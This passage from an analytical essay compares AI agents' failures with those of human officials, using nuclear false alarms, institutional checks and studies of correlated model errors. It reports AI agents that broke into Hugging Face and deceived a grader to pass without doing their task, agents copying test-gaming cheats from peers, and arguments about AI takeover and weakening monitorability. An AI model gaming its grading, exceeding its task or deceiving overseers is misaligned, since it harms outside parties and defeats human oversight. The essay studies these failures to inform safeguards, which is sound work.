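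METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive. Most of the agents appeared to want to learn how OpenAI would score them so they could pass without doing the task. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Scoring was the primary motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. These counts are rough because AI programs did the classifying, the investigators did not have time to check it carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

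The agents bungled some of the attack. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them and hoped only to find something useful. They also believed that an automated grader would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Greenblatt (2026) also reports, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that this belief was false. OpenAI was not running such a check, and the agents had already found a way to cheat that would have earned them full marks. In Reason's terms, the attack involved a mistake because its plan rested on a false belief.

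The attack was also a violation. METR found that agents often wrote that it was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent acknowledged that it was going beyond its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to send a researcher a polite email asking for access to private data, because it regarded this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). No agent alerted a human, although a handful considered it. The agents aimed most of their deception at the grader and did not seem especially interested in deceiving people.

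But neither label explains why so many agents pursued the same goal. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit particular flaws, but they pursued a passing score instead. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. For OpenAI it counts as an error, since the agents didn't do what they were meant to do, but as an attempt to get a passing score it was determined and often skilful, very unlike being distracted by French poetry. Agents that were running out of time passed their notes to others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group.

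The incident also shows how much error incoherence depends on which attempts are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had faced the same choice and 700 had attacked, the pass-or-fail formula would give an error incoherence of 0.965, even though the attack depended on many agents working together. But of the 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, so counting only those agents gives a figure below 0.1. The formula doesn't really suit either case, because it assumes independent attempts and these agents influenced one another.

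Human officials behave like this too. A hospital manager whose job depends on short waiting times might find ways to record a wait as over before the patient has seen a doctor. These AI failures are therefore still comparable to those of officials, but of officials who game their targets rather than those who make honest mistakes. The agents' impossible tasks also resemble those of the British Rail shunters, whose rules sometimes left them no permitted way to couple wagons. But the shunters broke the rules to do the job they had been given, while the agents did so to make it look as if they had done theirs.

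It is unclear how much the case reveals about AI in general. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and adds that the models were running without the safeguards on its public products. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, treats the attack mainly as a lesson about how organizations control such systems. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) instead saw "exactly what has been predicted" by people who worry about AI with the wrong aims. These readings are compatible because the agents were pursuing something their developers did not want, and better controls could have stopped them.

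This was not the only such case. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive, but it did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them. METR collected the incidents from its own tests, public documents and anonymous disclosures by companies. It picked only the most interesting cases from its own tests, but included every public case that was described in enough detail. The list is therefore good evidence that AI agents commit violations as well as errors, but it can't be used to estimate how often they commit either.

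### What greater capability would change

As the remarks by Domingos and Hawking suggested, greater capability should reduce bungling but could make a wrong aim more dangerous.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known skeptics of the danger that AI systems will pursue the wrong aims. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect companies to prevent most accidents because unreliable products are bad for business, with regulation where that incentive falls short. They favor familiar engineering precautions, such as giving a system only the access it needs and making its actions reversible.

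"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Its main argument is that organizations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would not be put in charge of a factory. The paper adds that agents trained to maximize a single score over a long period will, in open-ended situations, be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

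The Hugging Face incident supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The behavior came to light in testing, in a model not intended for release, and Hugging Face was able to cut off the agents' access. As far as METR could establish, the agents had not found a general way to fool the grader they imagined by the time the investigation period ended. But the argument depends on tests being contained well enough that mistakes do little damage, and this test was contained so poorly that the agents harmed an outside company even without finding one.

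It also assumes that organizations will respond sensibly to what they learn. Kendiukhov doubts this in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Kendiukhov argues that most stories of AI takeover feature a brilliant machine because their writers assume humanity will defend itself competently. If it doesn't, a system only slightly more capable than people might be able to take over. For example, a government could order a company to switch off its safety measures, or a company could skip a precaution because it added 2% to costs. Some people might openly help a hostile system because they found doing so exciting or profitable.

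One of Kendiukhov's examples shows how a human error can give a model a wrong aim. While OpenAI was training a model, a programming bug reversed the sign of its reward. The company had told its human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the training pushed the model to write the most explicit text it could, whatever the request, and the model learned to do so. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training had finished.

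Such anecdotes show that capable organizations do careless things, but not that they would keep doing them as the danger became obvious. Kendiukhov gives no probability for the scenarios. Readers who replied to the essay reasonably objected that AI of limited ability seems less likely to kill everyone, and might first damage computer networks or chip factories enough to halt its own development. They also objected that a disaster short of catastrophe might frighten organizations into taking more care.

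An AI might cause a catastrophe without having a wrong aim. In one fictional scenario, companies and governments replace experts with worse AI systems because investors and politicians believe the hype. Eventually an AI warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war. The story's author considers this very unlikely, but notes that it requires much less capable AI than a takeover does and that an AI with only good intentions could cause it. Better AI would not necessarily remove the problem, since people's trust in AI could grow faster than its abilities.

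A superintelligent system would probably make mistakes too, if only because people would give it harder problems and more authority. If a new system makes a tenth as many uncaught errors as the old one over the same number of actions, but each error does a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm is ten times greater.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more worried about wrong aims. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano is concerned that training rewards models for high scores, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The three-year forecast is a personal judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check it against. However,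 the Hugging Face agents are a clear example of models gaming their grading, and research on how agents pick up cheating from one another suggests that this behavior can spread.

*The Hot Mess of AI* disagrees with Christiano less than its talk of industrial accidents suggests. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and another between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments, where the targets were things like correct answers, but they worry that when developers choose a poor target, this gap will come to dominate as models improve.

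The last row of the earlier table, where the bias was 0.5, can illustrate this. Suppose that 0.4 of this bias came from imperfect learning and 0.1 from a badly chosen target. If further progress removes the imperfect learning and all of the scatter, the error falls a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, and error incoherence falls from 0.75 to 0. All of the remaining error comes from the target the developers chose. Because no scatter is left, asking the model again or averaging a thousand of its answers would give the same wrong result.

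## How institutions survive officials' errors, and which safeguards work on AI

People often cannot tell whether an official is incompetent or corrupt until the damage is done. Political thinkers have therefore looked for arrangements that limit the harm in either case.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that the central problem of politics is how to organize institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage". Philosophers since Plato had asked who should rule, he wrote, and that question invites answers like "the wisest", which are useless because nobody knows how to get a government that is reliably wise. Popper suspected that rulers had rarely been above average in morals or intellect, but his argument requires only that governments are not always good or wise.

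James Madison worked on the same problem in 1788 while defending the proposed US Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote in *Federalist 51*. He regarded dependence on the people as the main control on a government, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well, chiefly dividing power between branches that could resist one another.

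Neither of them had to find out whether a particular official was honest. But their safeguards depend on general facts about people, such as that they want to keep their jobs and cannot be in two places at once. Only some of these facts are also true of AI systems.

### Dividing power

Madison wanted each branch of government to have "a will of its own". He thought its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the other branches, and should not depend on them for their pay. He also relied on self-interest, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's powers loses some of their own power, so even a selfish senator has a reason to object.

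AI developers do something similar when they use one model to check another, but the checking model has no position to defend. If one company trains both models, the checker is no more independent than a Senate appointed by the president, and the two models may have the same faults. The company could create a rival interest by rewarding the checker for every fault it finds, although the checker might then learn to report faults that aren't there. Having many agents is not enough, since none of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human.

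Separating access works better because it does not depend on ambition. If one program can prepare a payment and only another can release it, neither can pay out money on its own, whatever its goals.

Popper noticed that power is also divided in a way nobody designed, because even the strongest tyrant depends on secret police, henchmen and hangmen, and has to make concessions to keep them. Popper thought this would remain true as long as no single person could gather enough physical power to dominate everyone else. Ordinary officials also depend on people who might question a foolish order or quietly fail to carry it out. An official whose staff are AI agents needs fewer such people. Agents can refuse too, as one did during the Hugging Face attack, but so far there is little reason to rely on them to do so.

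The two-person rule divides a single decision between two people. In the launch centers for American Minuteman missiles, two officers had to turn keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Suppose each officer would wrongly go along with a bad order one time in ten. If they judge independently, both go along one time in 100. If the second officer copies the first half the time, both go along 5.5 times in 100, so the rule prevents only half as many errors.

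A second copy of the same model is a poor choice for the second officer. Software also has no equivalent of the distance between the switches unless somebody builds one. An agent that can find one token in an unrelated file, as the PocketOS agent did, might well find two. The second key has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, which in practice often means with a person. That person must then actually examine the decision. The same difficulty arises when commanders approve targets proposed by software.

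### Appeals and reasons

Appeals work if the second judge is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. An appeal from a model to a person, or to a very different system, can meet this condition. An appeal to the same model usually can't, although a second attempt may help if the model's errors vary between attempts.

The person affected must also know that there is something to appeal. People can miss this when a human official makes the decision, but they are more likely to miss it when nobody realizes that a program made it. In Ryan Calo's example, borrowers who are refused loans because of the social network they use might never learn why.

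Software is in one respect easier to review than a judge. A reviewer can give a model the same file with only the applicant's surname changed, and repeat the test a hundred times. An appeal court cannot make a judge rehear a case with a different defendant to see whether the sentence changes. If the reviewer finds a fault in the model, the developer can correct every copy of the program, whereas a court has to persuade many judges to change their habits.

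Institutions also make officials give reasons, partly to explain what led to a decision. This depends on officials knowing their own reasons and reporting them honestly, which people often fail to do. Models have the same weakness. Schneier and Sanders warn that a language model asked to check its work can invent plausible explanations for its errors.

Many AI models, though, write out their reasoning as they work, as the Hugging Face agents did. This gives developers evidence that courts lack, since nobody has a transcript of what a judge was thinking. But according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, and several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability,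 and that developers should not give up the ability to monitor AI in exchange for greater capability.

Stated reasons also serve to justify the decision, and for this purpose it matters less what the decision-maker was really thinking. If a letter refuses housing benefit because the applicant earns £30,000 and the limit is £25,000, a reviewer can check both figures. The refusal is wrong if either figure is wrong, whether a clerk or a model wrote the letter. This check works almost unchanged for AI, but only for decisions with rules definite enough to check against.

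### Delay, removal and punishment

A waiting period gives an angry official time to calm down and a tired one time to sleep. A delay doesn't improve a model's decisions in this way, because a model is neither angry nor tired. If it receives the same file tomorrow, its answer will come from the same range of possibilities as today.

Delay can still help by giving other people time to notice an error. Railway's 48-hour grace period for deletions does this, and it would work equally well against a careless employee. But somebody has to notice before the delay ends, and while a car rental business quickly finds out that its bookings are missing, a wrongly stopped pension might go unnoticed for weeks. Delaying every action would also remove much of the speed that makes AI agents attractive, so delays make most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

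The safeguard Popper (1988) cared about most was removal. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, he restated his question as how to get rid of bad rulers without violence. An AI system should be easier to remove than a ruler, because a company can switch it off or go back to an earlier version without facing protests from the system's supporters.

But first somebody has to find out that the system has done something wrong. O'Keefe and Winter report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026, two months before Hugging Face, and that independent researchers discovered this only later. The organization must also be able to manage without the system, which is difficult for a benefits office that no longer employs clerks. And the system must be unable to prevent its own removal. Popper's definition of democracy includes a similar condition, that rulers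 must not be able to easily destroy the institutions through which the public can dismiss them.

People also have to know whom to remove. Popper opposed proportional representation partly because it tends to produce coalitions, in which every party can blame its partners and voters can't hold any of them responsible. The PocketOS deletion had the same problem, because the agent, PocketOS and Railway all contributed. Replacing only the model would have left the token exposed and the confirmation step missing.

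Popper mentions that the citizens of ancient Athens could banish someone purely as a precaution, without trying them or considering them guilty. This custom suits AI rather well. Banishment was hard on the person, but a company that withdraws a model as a precaution has much less of that worry, if any, and it need not first decide whether the model made a mistake or had a wrong aim.

Of the safeguards used on officials, punishment works least well on AI. It deters officials who can foresee it, care about it and connect it with what they did. A prison sentence doesn't deter a model, and the model's owner pays any fine. Developers can instead train a model not to repeat an error, which changes its behavior directly. But they can only correct errors they detect, so this training may favor errors that are harder to detect.

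The Hugging Face agents responded to the prospect of disqualification, many by trying to deceive the grader they imagined. Human officials who fear punishment also hide things. Punishing the companies and managers who give an AI system its powers is more promising than punishing the system, because they have money and reputations to lose.

### Whether a model knows when to ask for help

Many of these safeguards work better if officials know when they lack the knowledge or skill to handle a case. A junior doctor who is unsure about a dose can call a senior one, and the hospital needs to check only the cases she refers, plus a sample of the rest.

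Schneier and Sanders argued in January 2025 that language models lack this useful quality. Human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and is also likely to say "I don't know" when asked about calculus. Language models' mistakes seemed to be scattered across subjects and were stated as confidently as correct answers. A calculus error might be as likely as the claim that cabbages eat goats. A company that uses a model for business advice therefore needs to test it for errors about basic facts, such as what money is, as well as about what makes a
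product profitable.

As a remedy, they suggested asking the model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers, a process that would exhaust a human official's patience. They also acknowledged that people share some of this odd behavior. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, but they also change people's answers to opinion polls.

The part about confidence is no longer true of every model. The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on many subjects in which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

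The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the published figures are enough to work out roughly what three of these models did with every 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and also by far the most wrong ones. Which model would make the best official depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a person handles each declined question for £20. If correcting a wrong answer also costs £20, Claude Opus 5.5 is the cheapest of the three, at about £700 per 100 questions, and Argon is the most expensive, at about £1,040. If a wrong answer costs £1,000, Argon costs about £3,100 per 100 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 about £17,700.

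Newer models are not necessarily more cautious. Carbon knew more than Argon but guessed more readily. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. The gap between 4% and 59% suggests that overconfidence is avoidable in language models and that developers have a good deal of control over it.

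These results don't settle the whole comparison with people. Human officials also bluff, but nobody gave them the same questions. The questions are unusually hard, because the October revision of the test removed those that models had largely mastered (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The rates don't show whether mistakes cluster by subject, which was the other half of Schneier and Sanders's argument. A model that answers "I don't know" in a quiz might still guess when acting as an agent, as the PocketOS agent did by its own account.

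### Three nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning is an especially hard test of these safeguards because leaders who believe missiles are coming may have only minutes to respond. That leaves no time for an appeal and very little for delay.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. Fighter planes took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Staff had accidentally let a simulated attack into the live warning system, and the computers displayed it. Officers caught the error within minutes by checking with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing.

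On 3 June 1980 a hardware fault caused displays at Strategic Air Command to show two incoming missiles and then a couple of hundred, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check its lines. These looked like real warnings but listed zero missiles. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos. People had contributed to the failure by designing a system that did not properly check for garbled messages. Officers became suspicious because the numbers kept changing and different command posts saw different things, and again the sensors had detected no attack. The fault recurred three days later, while NORAD was still trying to find its cause.

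The best-known false alarm took place in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, did not fully trust the new system, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radar. Petrov had no power to launch missiles himself, and it is uncertain what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

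A person caused the 1979 alarm, so it gives weak support for keeping a person in charge of the machine, though these stories are often told as an argument for doing so. In both American cases, officers recovered by checking a source of information that the fault had not affected. An automated system could do that too, if its designers gave it access to separate sensors and programmed it to wait until they agreed.

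Petrov's judgment is harder to automate. His most important evidence was his expectation that a first strike would be large, which was not in the satellite data. A program built only to recognize rocket flames could not have taken this into account. A modern language model probably could, and might reason as he did, but not necessarily reliably. Petrov's reasoning was also fallible, because it would have led him to dismiss a small strike aimed at Soviet leaders as a false alarm.

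Petrov also said later that he had thought the odds were about even. A model that unsure would do well to decline to answer on AA-Omniscience. But Petrov had to say something, and silence might have been dangerous. An institution therefore needs to decide in advance what should happen when the person or machine on duty doesn't know. In this case, the safer default was to assume there was no attack.

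### Whether good organization is enough

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American near misses to test two theories about dangerous technology.

High-reliability theory came largely from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to the theory, an organization can be extremely safe if its leaders put safety first, it has backups for people and equipment, staff on the spot can act on their own judgement, and it keeps learning from mistakes.

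The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In his theory of normal accidents, some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody has foreseen, and so tightly connected that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Good management makes accidents in such systems rarer but cannot eliminate them.

The two theories disagree most sharply about backups. If two independent alarms each miss one attack in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000. Sagan replied that backups are often less independent than they look, make a system harder to understand, and can tempt people to take greater risks. Sometimes the safeguard itself causes the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Alarms then rang at other bases in the region.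 At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

Another of Sagan's cases is the crash of an American B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The plane had been flying near the base at Thule partly so that, if contact with the base's warning radar was lost, the crew could check whether the radar was still standing. It caught fire and crashed on the sea ice with four nuclear bombs on board. No nuclear explosion followed, but Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base, or if a bomb had gone off, it might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

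He also doubted that organizations learn as well as high-reliability theory requires. Days after the incident at Volk Field, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack had been running when a satellite came into view, and the operators took it for a real missile. Simulated data also caused the alarm of 1979, seventeen years later. Military officers had reason not to dwell on such events, because a frank report could damage a career.

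Sagan found more near misses than he had expected and concluded that the history fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had described how some organizations work very safely and had never promised that others could prevent all accidents by copying them. A defender of high-reliability theory can also read the near misses as evidence that the backups worked, since somebody stopped every one of these alarms.

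The dispute matters for AI because people usually propose making an unreliable model safe by adding checks, including other models. On Sagan's view, each new check is another part that can fail, and a test can be as dangerous as the thing it tests. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. But Sagan's cases do not show that checks do more harm than good. Without separate sensors, the alarms of 1979 and 1980 would have been much more dangerous.

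The record of nuclear alarms can't settle the matter because it contains only alarms that people survived. If one had led to a full nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. The record is also too short to prove much. Even if each of the three alarms described above had carried a one-in-five chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war all three times would have been about half (0.8³ = 0.512).

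A 1980 report by Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 147 occasions in 18 months when American officers held a conference to evaluate a possible missile threat. Most of these were probably far less dangerous than the three famous cases, so surviving them is weak evidence of how the system would handle a convincing false alarm. It is more useful to ask how many safeguards were left when each near miss ended, and whether the one that worked was there by design or by luck.

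This problem is much less serious for most AI failures so far. PocketOS lost its database, and its founder wrote about it the next day. Investigators can count both accidents of that size and near misses if companies report them. But they cannot tell from a good record in small accidents how well the same safeguards would stop a failure that nobody survives to report.

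## One error repeated across many cases

Because a model can repeat one mistake everywhere, two systems with the same error rate can carry very different risks.

Suppose a benefits agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 1% of them are wrong on average. If many officials decide the cases and err independently, they will make about 100 errors a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the total typically varies, is only about 10:

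√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

A year with more than 150 errors would be extraordinary.

Now suppose that one program decides every case. Each year there is a 1% chance that it has a fault that makes all 10,000 of its decisions wrong, and otherwise it makes no errors. The average is still 100 errors a year, but the standard deviation is about 995.

Most real systems fall in between. The correlation between errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If the errors in any two of the 10,000 cases had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation would rise from 10 to about 100.

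This matters when the harm grows faster than the number of errors, but hardly at all if every wrong decision does the same damage and the agency can reverse it later. A tribunal that can hear 500 appeals a year can easily handle 100 wrong decisions, but would need 20 years to hear 10,000. A good record is also less reassuring, because a program with this fault rate has a 90% chance of making no errors in ten years.

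People can cause errors on this scale too. The technology writer Malik cites the 2021 outage in which a Facebook employee ran a command that took down Instagram and WhatsApp for six hours. An error's scale depends on how many cases one decision affects, and software tends to raise that number.

### Checkers who miss the same things

Safeguards have the same problem. Suppose three checkers examine every decision and each misses 1% of the errors. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss the same one only once in a million times:

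0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

But suppose a tenth of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading form. That cause alone makes all of them miss one error in 1,000, so the checks are about a thousand times less reliable than they looked. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a design fault shared by a whole aircraft fleet is another example. A fourth checker who reads the same form would make almost no difference, so the agency would do better to fix the form.

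In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

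Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Several students made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. The officials in the first example would probably do the same, so the assumption that they make a steady 100 errors a year is somewhat optimistic.

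Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of model, agent software and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had computed the wrong circle around three points. The excess was proportionally smaller than the students'. But among agent programs written in the same language, shared failures were between 17 and 155 times the expected number, so the smaller overall excess doesn't show that agents' failures are more independent than students'.

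Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very unreliable program accounts for more than half of the 387, and without it the average would have been about 173. Voting is much better at overruling one bad program than at catching a mistake that most of the voters share, and at least one group in 20 still failed 419 tests.

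### How much language models overlap

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

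Models can agree on an answer marked wrong without sharing a fault, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models agreed on the same "wrong" answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or there was more than one right answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models and allowed for tempting options. Pairs of models still gave the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, but the excess was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the pairs whose writing was least alike.

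Stronger overlap appears when good models grade other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of independent graders:

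effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For these three models, the formula gives an effective number of 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent voters. Adding five weaker models to a larger panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But this independence is only useful if the added models are also accurate enough. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the original three's majority, which was right 93.3% of the time.

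Asking different models helps more than asking one model repeatedly. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities that are hard to look up. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for two answers from different models. By the same formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models to about 1.65.

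The pattern also appears in programming and law. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that letting five AI-written programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

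The overlap in errors varies a good deal between tasks and models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, although several other models it compared averaged 0.90. An organization that uses two models to check each other therefore has to measure how much their errors overlap on its own work.

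Kim and colleagues also simulated how overlap might affect job applicants. Each employer used a model to rank the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview at all. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But if the models were wrong about someone, applying elsewhere would have helped little.

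### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that begin with independent faults can also pick up faults from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and a correct program would fail it. Their instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and required them to report any task they could not complete as specified. Making a program pass the faulty test anyway counted as a violation.

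Only 7% of agents did this when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read one another's earlier work, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. Among agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

To find out what caused this, Vaid planted the same cheat in the teams' records and varied the details. Agents copied it far more often when it was labeled accepted. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents seem to have treated the label partly as permission, but a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass.

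Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

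The cheating did not always continue. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

The 94% is not a general rate for AI agents. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, the result shows that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will misbehave in a team. The Hugging Face attack suggests that this also holds outside designed experiments, since one agent in it gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

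### Mixing people and machines

If models tend to share their blind spots, a person may be a better second checker than another model. Radpour (2026) argues this about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. People miss hazards because they are tired, distracted or used to taking a risk, and a language model has none of these problems. An AI system that misses 30% of hazards could still be useful to a researcher who misses 20%.

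Radpour projects that a researcher who misses 20% of hazards and an AI system that misses 30% would together miss 6%, and that a tired researcher who misses half of all hazards would miss only 15% with the same help. These figures come from multiplying the two miss rates (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), not from measurement, and they assume that the misses are independent and that the researcher acts on every correct warning. If the AI system missed everything the researcher missed, the pair would still miss 20%. Radpour also cites two other medical studies. In one, diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians had AI support, and in the other, misdiagnoses fell by 37%. These results are closer to real evidence, but they come from clinics rather than laboratories.

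*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* provides more direct support. In its tests, mixed groups of physicians and language models diagnosed patients from written descriptions more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. When the models missed a diagnosis, a physician often supplied it.

People and models get some of the same cases wrong, though. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared five AI systems with physicians on 150 cases. All five systems gave the wrong leading diagnosis in eight cases, and in seven of those every physician who answered was wrong too.

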